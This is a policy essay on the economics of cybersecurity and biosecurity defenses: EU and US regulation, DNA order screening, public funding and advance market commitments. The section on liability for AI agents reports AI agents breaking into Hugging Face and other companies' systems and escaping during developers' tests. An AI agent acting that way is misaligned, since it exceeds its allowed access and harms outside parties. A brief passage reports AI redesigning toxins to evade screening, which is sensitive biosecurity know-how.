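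The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice, according to the European Commission's overview of the act. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines. The duties cover products already on the market, including those a manufacturer no longer supports, though Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that manufacturers don't have to search old products for flaws.

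The main duties start on December 11, 2027, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirmed in late November. From then on, manufacturers may not release products with known exploitable flaws. They must list a product's main software components, test its security regularly, and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where appropriate, updates must install automatically by default. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Products sold before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so the rules will do little to secure a waterworks' twenty-year-old pump controllers.

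The act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the component's maintainers and, if it has written a fix, to share the code. This turns work a company did for itself into a public good. But the company doesn't have to pay the maintainers for checking the report, and if fifty manufacturers run AI scanners on the same library, the maintainers could receive fifty reports of the same flaw.

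The EU Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover open-source software if its makers don't earn money from it. Organizations that support such software over the long term, which the act calls stewards, have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with regulators. The European Commission confirms that stewards face no fines. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives December 2027 as the start date for all their duties, including reporting. The PHP Foundation looks like a steward, while a company that sells a product containing PHP would have a manufacturer's full duties for that product.

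The second law gives victims a claim for compensation. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. Liability is strict, so a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

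Several provisions address the obstacles that protected software companies from liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce that liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective.

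| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes action | Regulators | Injured people |
| What triggers it | A missing precaution or report | Damage from a defective product |
| When it starts | Reporting in September 2026, most other duties in December 2027 | Products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Unpaid open-source work | Outside the act, with light duties for stewards | Outside the directive |
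| Commercial product with open-source parts | The manufacturer is responsible | The manufacturer may be liable |
| Largest payment | €15 million or 2.5 percent of revenue | No general cap |

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used purely for work, or the loss of data not used for work at all. A patient injured by a hacked infusion pump could sue its manufacturer, but neither the hospital nor its suppliers could use the directive to recover income they lost during the attack. The directive therefore covers physical harm better than the financial losses that made up most of the damage from NotPetya and the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

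The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. Germany published its law on October 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The next day, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage. Britain is considering similar rules. Its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is consulting until January 14, 2027, and expects to report late that year.

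### The American course

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy asked Congress to make software companies liable for insecure products and to stop powerful companies from using contracts to avoid that liability. A safe harbor would have protected companies that followed good development practices. Congress never passed such a law.

The administration also used the government's buying power by requiring companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the Trump administration dropped this general requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it promised to reduce the burden of regulation.

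Starks (2026) reports in *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* that the current administration's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, gave a speech blaming decades of "under-resourcing and deprioritization" of basic security for problems that AI is now exposing. That diagnosis would support either mandatory rules or more funding. Federal policy relies more on voluntary cooperation, and an American water utility with a flawed controller still has to depend mostly on its contract with the supplier. Large suppliers that also sell in Europe may improve their American products anyway, since maintaining two versions of their software is expensive.

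### Minimum standards for essential services

Some protections depend on the operator as well as the supplier. A manufacturer's patch, for example, doesn't protect a waterworks that hasn't installed it. Where one operator's weakness exposes the rest, a minimum standard can serve the same purpose as Varian's standard of care without waiting for a disaster and a lawsuit. Where plants are separate, a standard can still correct for the losses that fall on the town rather than the company.

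In March 2023 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of public water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency had skipped the proper procedure for making a new rule and that small systems couldn't afford to comply. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before anyone could find out whether the inspections would make water systems safer.

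The complaint about cost is partly justified. Suppose a rule requires monitoring that costs $100,000 a year at every water plant. A city with 100,000 households would pay $1 per household, but a village with 500 would pay $200. If the village can't raise its water bills, it may put off replacing pipes or buy the cheapest product that satisfies the inspector.

The tenth member of the network has the same problem on a larger scale. To meet the standard of care, it has to raise its spending from $3.5 million to $9.8 million. If it has only $5 million, it can afford one unit of effort, and the network's chance of failure is 37 percent instead of 14 percent. Fining it for the shortfall would leave it with even less to spend.

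A rule for operators like these needs a source of money, such as the subsidy for the tenth member or permission to charge customers more. Healey and colleagues suggest that new rules for water might come with federal funding. Regulators could also let small plants comply by buying a shared monitoring service or disconnecting their controls from the internet, which may cost much less.

A richer operator, such as a payment processor that could spread an attack to fifty banks, needs no subsidy because it has plenty of revenue and can pass the cost of security on to customers through its fees. EU countries may require operators of essential services to use products that exceed the Cyber Resilience Act's standards, so regulators can concentrate the extra burden on operators whose failure would spread.

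### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening has a similar weakness, because a buyer whom one company rejects can try another. A company that screens also bears costs that a careless competitor avoids.

In 2024 the US government published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. This gives companies with academic customers a strong reason to comply, but a terrorist could still look for a company that serves other markets. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Requiring every seller to screen would close more of the gap, and the European Commission proposed such a requirement in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

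A screening law also has to specify how well the screening must work. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Many of those companies already screened their orders, so requiring them to own screening software would have changed little. Regulators could send disguised test orders and penalize companies that fill them.

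AI makes fixed lists of dangerous sequences less reliable. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The developers then improved the programs, which still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. A rule that named one program or list would soon have been out of date. Buyers can avoid even a good rule by ordering from another country, and machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory need separate controls.

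### Evidence that rules change behavior

Breach-notification laws, which make companies tell people when someone has stolen their data, provide some of the best evidence. They don't require any particular defense, but a company that has to announce a breach bears more of its cost. American states adopted these laws at different times, which let Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compare states with and without them in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

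"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. The paper attributes at most 35 percent of known cases of identity theft to breaches, so the laws would have prevented at most about 2 percent of all identity theft.

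Part of the reduction may have come from customers watching their accounts after a warning rather than from better security. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because a national company that improved its security in response to California's law would have protected customers in states without one, making the two groups of states look more alike. Either way, the result supports notification as a cheap first step but gives little reason to expect that disclosure alone will close a large gap.

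There is no comparable evidence yet for the European laws. The Commission has until September 2028 to report on the new reporting platform and until December 2030 to evaluate the Cyber Resilience Act as a whole. A rise in reported attacks before then could mean that manufacturers are reporting more honestly, that attackers are more active, or both.

### Small developers, paper compliance and safe harbors

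Critics worry that security rules will drive out small developers, who can't spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over millions of customers. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act alone is more than 80 pages long, according to Jones Day (2026). The act reduces the burden by exempting unpaid open-source work and by waiving fines for small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour deadline. Makers of ordinary products can also assess their own compliance.

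A wider exemption for small companies would be a mistake, because a small company can cause a lot of harm. RSC, the Romanian supplier through which ransomware reached 26 hospitals, served far more patients than its size suggests. It makes more sense to set duties by how many people depend on a product and to help small suppliers meet those duties.

Liability is also weak against a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. Mandates have an advantage here because an inspector can fine the company for lacking a precaution before anything goes wrong. The firm worth $50 million, for example, turned down a $1 million precaution against a billion-dollar disaster. If it faced a $15 million fine and a one-in-ten chance of inspection, its expected fine would be $1.5 million, so the precaution would be cheaper. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect if insurers were willing to cover the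 risk.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Equifax had regular audits and still missed a critical patch. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that manufacturers still lack the EU technical standards they need to assess some important products themselves. Firewalls and intrusion-detection systems will need an outside assessment even when those standards are ready, so the act could delay some of the AI tools that defenders want to buy. The delay may be worthwhile for a program with access to an entire network, but not if assessors take so long that hospitals keep using worse tools.

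Specific rules with results that anyone can check are less vulnerable to box-ticking. Britain, for example, has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024, and an inspector can test for one in minutes. The Mirai botnet spread by trying such passwords. For more complicated products, regulators can learn more by attacking a sample themselves, or having an AI model do it, than by reading a written policy.

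Safe harbors involve a similar trade-off. A clear list of required practices assures a careful company that it won't lose a lawsuit over an attack nobody could have stopped. But if the list requires too little, companies will do only that much. If the network's safe harbor required one unit of effort from each member instead of 1.97, the tenth member would stop at one, the others would have no reason to do more, and the chance of failure would be 37 percent. A better safe harbor would expire unless officials updated it, and it would never protect a company that knew about a serious flaw and didn't fix it.

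### Liability for what AI agents do

AI agents make it harder to decide who should pay. OpenAI could probably have prevented its agents from breaking into Hugging Face more cheaply than Hugging Face could have kept them out, since Hugging Face has to guard against every possible intruder. Varian's rule would therefore make OpenAI liable for the losses of Hugging Face and its users. Anthropic's models have also broken into other people's systems, and Starks notes that the company disclosed a fourth such incident in September 2026.

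When an AI agent carries out an attack without anyone's instruction, the victim faces one fewer obstacle than a victim of hackers, because the agent's developer can't blame a criminal. But the victim still has to trace the agent to its developer.

The new European directive will help some victims of AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, even if another company built the underlying model. The company isn't liable for money the agent loses. The same article reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive because it is a company. In 2025 the Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate AI liability law that would have made fault easier to prove.

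When an AI agent harms outsiders, the developer, the business that deployed it or the user may each have been able to prevent the harm. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same agent, and each could prevent a certain kind of damage by spending $10,000 on tighter permissions. If the developer could prevent the same damage for all of them by spending $2 million on the model, it should be liable, because the businesses would have to spend $10 million in total. If the damage instead comes from one hospital giving the agent a password to its entire patient database, the hospital can prevent it more cheaply, and the developer may not know about the password.

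Many failures will involve both the developer and the business. The developer has to build an agent that respects its limits, and the business has to set sensible ones. Neither precaution is much use without the other, so this is a weakest-link problem, and a negligence rule with a separate standard for each party would suit it better than making the developer pay for everything. Strict liability makes more sense for agents that escape during a developer's own tests, because only the developer can set the agent's limits or decide whether to run the test.

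## Government funding of shared defenses

Liability and security rules work when a court or regulator can hold someone responsible for failing to take a precaution. They do little for a free software library whose volunteers have no obligation to fix it, or for a village water utility that can't afford to comply. Someone has to fund the defenses in these cases.

### Matching the money to the problem

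Public money is the right remedy when a provider can't charge the people it protects, when an operator that endangers others can't pay for its own protection, or when one provider could serve everyone.

| Problem | Example | How to pay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can't charge its users | Published vulnerability records, outbreak warnings | A public agency, or a long contract with a nonprofit | One budget decision can end the service |
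| The weakest operator can't pay | A village waterworks on a shared network | A subsidy for that operator | Operators exaggerate their needs |
| One team could do the work for everyone | Repairing a shared library | A grant to that team | The funder picks the wrong team |
| Nobody knows which approach will work | A new tool that repairs code automatically | A prize | Nobody maintains the winning tool |

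A prize pays for results, so the government doesn't have to guess which team is best. But competitors need money to start, and many good teams have none. For products that take years to develop, such as vaccines, a government can promise to buy the result instead.

None of these reasons applies to a large bank's own monitoring. The bank has the money and bears much of the loss itself, so a rule or a fine would cost taxpayers less than government funding.

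### How public money can replace private spending

A grant achieves nothing if it pays for something the recipient would have bought anyway. The private water company in the first example bears a tenth of the losses from an outage, so it buys only one $100,000 step of monitoring, although three would be best for everyone together. The table compares four ways to help the company, assuming it buys any step on which it at least breaks even.

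| Help offered | Steps the company buys | Cost to the government | Extra loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 toward monitoring | 1 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Half the cost of every step | 1 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 90 percent of the cost of every step | 3 | $270,000 | $500,000 |
| 60 percent of the second step and 90 percent of the third | 3 | $150,000 | $500,000 |

In the first two rows, the company's owners keep the money and the town is no safer. The approach in the last row works best, but the government has to know that the company would have bought the first step without funding.

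To bring a buyer to the social optimum, a subsidy has to cover *r*/(1 + *r*) of the cost of the last step, where *r* is the ratio of other people's losses to the buyer's own. For the water company *r* is 9, so the right rate is 90 percent. A dollar-for-dollar match covers half the cost, which is right only when *r* is 1. A match would roughly suit a company like Jaguar Land Rover, where *r* was somewhat below 1, but would do nothing for the water company.

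In a village that can't afford even the first step, however, the same $100,000 grant would prevent $1.5 million of expected losses a year.

Public grants can also displace private donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because the charities cut back on fundraising. If the PHP Foundation reacted the same way to a $400,000 grant, it would end up only about $100,000 better off. A software foundation with corporate sponsors may behave differently from a typical charity, but a funder could still make its grant conditional on the foundation maintaining its other income.

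### What governments have tried

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year prize competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Each task cost about $152 on average.

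The contest paid $8.5 million to the winners of the final and $21 million to small companies at the start and to the semifinalists, for a total of $29.5 million. This made it closer to a series of grants with a prize at the end. Without the early money, the contest would probably have attracted mainly teams with rich backers.

DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open-source software and offered another $1.4 million, about a twentieth of the prize money, for putting the tools into real use. But members of Team Atlanta, which won, wrote in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed after the contest. They built a way to run such systems locally and used it to find ten new bugs in eight projects. The teams' skills may have lasted better than their software,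 since Trail of Bits, which came second, later supplied the engineers for OpenAI's Patch the Planet.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, pays maintainers of widely used free software to do specific work that companies seldom sponsor. Its budget was about €17 million in 2024. The agency put roughly €205,000 into PHP, part of which paid for an outside security audit that reported 27 findings, 17 of them relevant to security. But the audit covered only selected parts of the code, and the weakness in PHP's clean-up routine remained until 2026. Fixing that weakness required someone to keep working on it, which a one-time audit does not provide.

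The United States has funded some of the most widely used shared defenses, though not reliably. The CVE catalogue gives every publicly known flaw a number, so that software companies, scanning tools and hospitals can all identify it the same way. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the catalogue under a federal contract. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would lapse the next day, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, extended it for 11 months. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the catalogue among the federal programs still operating in July 2026. A second federal database adds severity scores and other details to the catalogue's records. In April 2026 the agency that runs this database stopped adding details for every flaw and began to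 prioritize the most important ones, because submissions had grown beyond what its staff could handle.

MS-ISAC, the warning-sharing center for state and local governments, lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and began charging membership fees. Until then it had been a club good that was free to members. A fee shows which members value the service, but it also drives away the towns with the least money.

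In a 2021 law, Congress provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity grants. States had to contribute 10 percent in the first year, rising to 40 percent in the fourth. The increase makes sense if the aim is to gradually end states' reliance on federal money, but it excludes more of the poorest places each year. The law also sensibly forbids states to replace their own spending with the grants, though officials can rarely prove what a city would have spent without them.

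Disease surveillance has had similar trouble. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national sewage-monitoring system in 2020. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the system's budget from about $125 million a year, which is less than 40 cents per American, to $25 million. Most of the system's laboratories test for a short list of known germs, so even the full budget pays for little of the sequencing that could reveal an unknown one.

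### What the newest commitments count

The main new American program is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. An executive order of June 2, 2026 required the Treasury to set it up with CISA and other agencies, and the government announced it on July 14, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The White House (2026) says the program relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources" and doesn't mention a budget. The program is therefore a commitment to coordinate rather than new funding.

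Gold Eagle checks incoming vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and passes those that qualify to CISA's existing disclosure system, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This could save maintainers a lot of time. If each report takes two hours to check, fifty reports of the same flaw take 100 hours, but only two with the duplicates removed. Someone still has to write the patch, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, as SC Media points out.

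*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about the clearinghouse overblown but think it could help organizations decide what to patch first. By late October, the clearinghouse was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. In the same article, Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, said that most flaws "can be safely ignored" and that agencies should start with systems exposed to the internet. If he is right, funding good prioritization may protect more people than funding more patches.

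Companies may also hesitate to report software flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank that reports its flaws to Gold Eagle could draw regulators' attention or lawsuits. As of July, the main legal protections for sharing such information were set to expire on September 30, 2026, according to National Law Review. Reporting a flaw helps everyone who uses the same software, but only the bank bears the legal risk, so reliable legal protection might help Gold Eagle more than a bigger budget.

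US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, requested $138 million for a program called AI for Cyber Operations in fiscal year 2027, up from $5 million the year before (Jamison, 2026, *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations*). Congress can change that amount. The money would cover both attack and defense, including surveillance, target selection, malware analysis and training. Without a breakdown, the defensive share is unknown, and much of what it buys will protect military networks.

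Funding for civilian defense is growing more slowly. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The increase of $77 million, or 3 percent, from the year before may barely cover inflation. More than $60 million would go toward hiring for critical positions, and at least $5 million would pay for AI-enabled security tests of civilian agencies. Cyber Command's request is about 28 times that $5 million, but the comparison is rough because CISA also uses AI in other programs.

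In December 2026, Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications and information agency, claimed that the alliance's spending on cyberdefense had risen tenfold, according to DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*. He was describing what NATO spends each year to defend its own systems, which he put somewhere between tens of millions and nearly hundreds of millions of dollars. Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* (2026) notes that he gave neither an exact total nor the period of the increase. Without the period, it is unclear how quickly spending grew.

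The sum is also small for an alliance of 32 countries. Browne's agency spends more than $2 billion a year on technology, according to ECO's *Agência digital da NATO subiu despesa com tecnologia em 30%* (2026), so $100 million would be less than 5 percent of that. He told reporters that the budget was sufficient and complained instead that purchasing takes 12 to 18 months. By then, the product NATO chose may no longer be the best one.

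Some of the work is clearly defensive. NATO uses AI to test its systems and to find and repair flaws, which takes more than 10 billion tokens a day from one provider, according to Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování*. That is about 300 billion a month, matching OpenAI's figure for NATO's use of its models, so the two numbers probably describe the same work. But The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reports that NATO also depends on civilian networks outside military control. Browne's tenfold increase doesn't include what member countries spend to protect those networks.

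### Three proposals

Washington think tanks have proposed larger programs. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, wants Congress to subsidize the use of frontier AI on important systems. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the security think tank CSIS, sets out a broader plan. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, proposes using AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

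| Proposal | What it would buy | For whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | Matching credits for finding and fixing flaws with frontier AI | Critical or widely used systems | $500 million, once |
| CSIS | Help with finding flaws and patching, and a research center that tracks breaches | Open-source projects, smaller businesses and local utilities | Not stated |
| Institute for Progress | Translation of 100 million lines of code by 2030 | Everyone who uses the software | $100 million |

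The Center for Data Innovation justifies its proposed $500 million program by pointing out that cyberattacks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. If the cost is $50 billion, the program would pay for itself by preventing only 1 percent of one year's losses, but the total cost of attacks doesn't show whether it would prevent that much. Its effect depends heavily on the matching terms. A dollar-for-dollar match would mostly attract companies that were going to buy the AI anyway, and credits like OpenAI's can't pay technicians. If all the money went to the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, each would get $10,000.

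CSIS chooses its recipients well. It expects open-source projects, smaller businesses and old industrial systems to fall behind without help, because they lack money, urgency and expertise. It also acknowledges that securing utilities will be expensive and require some custom work. But it gives no cost estimate, so Congress can't tell whether the plan would need $100 million or $10 billion. The research center probably has the strongest economic case. It would collect anonymous reports of breaches and publish trends every quarter, and published figures of this kind are a public good. CSIS also wants the government to set a security baseline for the software it buys, which could improve products for other customers too.

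The Great Refactor best fits the case for a single provider. One good translation of a library protects all its users, and at $1 a line it would be cheap if AI does most of the translating. But the government could end up paying for code nobody adopts. Maintainers would have to trust a version they didn't write, in a language they may not know, and a translation can add bugs while removing old ones. The tools from DARPA's contest had a similar adoption problem. A safer plan would pay for a few libraries first, including several years of upkeep, and expand only if their maintainers switched to the translated versions.

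### Why governments may spend too little

Governments can underinvest in shared defenses too, though economists often write as though a government will spend the right amount once they show that a market won't. GAO finds that the US government is still not moving as fast as cyber threats require. Starks reports that in September 2026 Nick Andersen, then the director of CISA, warned security professionals that without quick changes they would one day have to explain to their families "why we didn't do enough." Andersen had an interest in a bigger budget for his agency, which GAO did not share.

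One reason governments underfund shared defenses is that voters don't reward them for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, nearly 16 times as much.

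The $15 is an average across past projects, so the next dollar might do less. Cyberattacks also differ from floods because attackers can adapt to defenses. But the political problem could easily be worse for software. Voters can see a levee and know when the river is high, but almost nobody in a town knows that its waterworks has installed monitoring. A mayor who spends the same money on road repairs gets credit for it before the next election.

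Offensive uses also compete for the same budget. When an AI model finds a flaw in foreign pump controllers, a military can use it, and the commanders who asked for the money get the benefit. If the government reports the flaw instead, the benefit spreads across thousands of waterworks, many of them in other countries. CSIS notes that national security agencies have sometimes kept unknown flaws for their own intelligence work. In those cases, the public pays for the discovery, but everyone who uses the software stays exposed. Separate budget lines for attack and defense would at least let Congress see how much of Cyber Command's $138 million would go toward defense.

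## Paying for defenses before a threat appears

Some defenses take so long to develop that someone has to pay for them before anyone knows whether the danger will arrive. RAND (2026) outlined nine safeguards against AI-enabled biological attacks and warned that some would take years to build and test. A government that waits for undeniable proof of the risk could have no safeguards ready when it needs them.

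Besides offering grants and prizes, a government can make an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to specification. Most experience with such promises comes from medical countermeasures, the drugs, vaccines, tests and devices kept for use in an outbreak or a biological, chemical or radiological attack.

### Why no ordinary market exists

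During the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, Pfizer found a promising antiviral drug, then shelved it when the outbreak ended. The company resumed the work after Covid-19 appeared, and the resulting pill, Paxlovid, took almost two years to reach patients, according to the Market Shaping Accelerator's *Advance Market Commitment for Broad-Spectrum Antivirals* (2024). Between the two outbreaks, Pfizer had no buyer for the drug. IFPMA, the drug industry's international association, says in *Strengthening global health security* (2026) that some drugs and vaccines have no routine commercial market because governments need them only in reserve.

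Timing further weakens the incentive to develop drugs before a pandemic. A company earns most of its profit from a drug while the patent lasts, and the patent may expire before a pandemic comes. A drug that stops an outbreak in its first week also sells far fewer doses than one that arrives after millions are sick, even though the early drug does much more good. And a drug that keeps patients from infecting others protects people who never pay for it.

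A developer may also fear that the buyer will force the price down once the drug has been developed. Suppose a company has spent $100 million developing a drug, and making enough doses for an emergency costs another $50 million. At that point, the company is better off selling the doses for $60 million than not selling them, even though it loses $90 million overall. A government under pressure to keep prices low can take advantage of this, and a company that expects this won't start development. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) adds that companies that do go ahead will tend to build factories that are too small. A binding promise helps because it fixes the price before the company spends the development money.

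### How large the promise has to be

In an invented example, a drug costs $100 million to develop and has a 25 percent chance of working. The disease it treats has a 10 percent chance of appearing. If it does, buyers would pay $1 billion for a working drug, which would prevent $20 billion of harm.

expected private revenue = 0.25 × 0.10 × $1 billion = $25 million

expected social benefit = 0.25 × 0.10 × $20 billion = $500 million

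The company would lose $75 million on average, so it turns down a project worth five times its cost to everyone together. Now suppose the government guarantees a payment *G* if the drug works, whether or not the disease ever appears. The company breaks even when

0.25 × (G + 0.10 × $1 billion) = $100 million

which makes *G* $300 million. The government pays only if the drug works, so the promise costs it $75 million on average. The table changes one assumption at a time.

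| Change to the example | Guaranteed payment needed |
|---|---|
| None | $300 million |
| The company expects the government to force the emergency price down to $200 million | $380 million |
| The company sees a one-in-five chance that a later government will cancel the promise | $375 million |
| The drug has a 10 percent chance of working | $900 million |
| All income comes eight years after the spending, and investors want 10 percent a year | $757 million |
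| The disease has a 40 percent chance of appearing | $0 |

The example leaves out the cost of making and storing the doses, and any profit for the company beyond what its investors require. It also assumes that no other drug would prevent the same harm. If an existing treatment could prevent half of it, the expected benefit would fall to $250 million. Most importantly, the example ignores the government's uncertainty about the drug's chance of success. The company knows more about its own drug, and the right payment triples if that chance is 10 percent instead of 25.

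### Anthrax and the limits of paying on delivery

In 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act to encourage companies to develop countermeasures against terrorist attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). The program had $5.6 billion to spend. The government awarded the first and largest contract, worth $877.5 million, to VaxGen, a small Californian company, for a new anthrax vaccine. The vaccine proved unstable, the Food and Drug Administration refused to let a trial begin, and the government canceled the contract in December 2006, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). Most of the money was due only on delivery, so the main loss was time. In *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract*, Miller expected the cancellation to delay a stockpile for 25 million people by at least three years.

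GAO blamed both the government and VaxGen. The government had awarded the contract before VaxGen had solved important manufacturing problems, and it wanted 25 million doses within two years, which would have been unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. VaxGen had also taken unrealistic risks. A small company that is short of money has little to lose by taking on a project that will probably fail, much as a judgment-proof firm has little to lose from a disaster. It may therefore accept such a project even when it gets paid only for results, which in theory should make it refuse.

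Large drug companies, which could have absorbed a failure, mostly stayed away from BioShield, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. The government began paying for research as well as promising to buy the results. On the day the government canceled VaxGen's contract, President Bush signed a law creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which supports late-stage development, manufacturing and purchase (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The law also let companies receive part of a contract's value at milestones before delivery.

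This mixture has worked better. By 2025 BARDA had supported about 100 FDA approvals, though that count doesn't show how many of those products would have succeeded without its support. Anthrax remained difficult, and the vaccine the FDA approved in 2023, Cyfendus, builds on the older one instead of using VaxGen's approach.

### The pneumococcal commitment

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes how donors paid a premium on early doses, and in exchange companies agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at a lower price.

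Suppliers could charge buyers no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. Planners expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that committed to supplying 15 percent of them secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each began with a 15 percent commitment. Tying the money to capacity gave companies a reason to build larger factories. If the fund had instead paid a bonus on every dose until the money ran out, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the full $1.5 billion, only more slowly.

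By 2016 the program was distributing more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives, but acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international program bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

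One comparison between two vaccines is weak evidence, and the three economists helped design the program. The program also had an easier task than BioShield. One pneumococcal vaccine already existed and others were in late trials, so the promised money mainly had to pay for factories. A commitment can probably speed up production, but this case is little evidence of whether one can lead to a new invention.

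Critics thought $3.50 was too generous, and both companies did stay when the price fell to $2.90. But a buyer loses more by offering too little than by offering too much. On one set of assumptions, Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was at least a 4 percent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price.

### Warp Speed and the canceled mRNA projects

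Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, used both development funding and advance orders to get Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna received about $955 million for development and then an order for 100 million doses at about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no development money from the program and accepted a $1.95 billion order that depended on FDA authorization. The FDA authorized both vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

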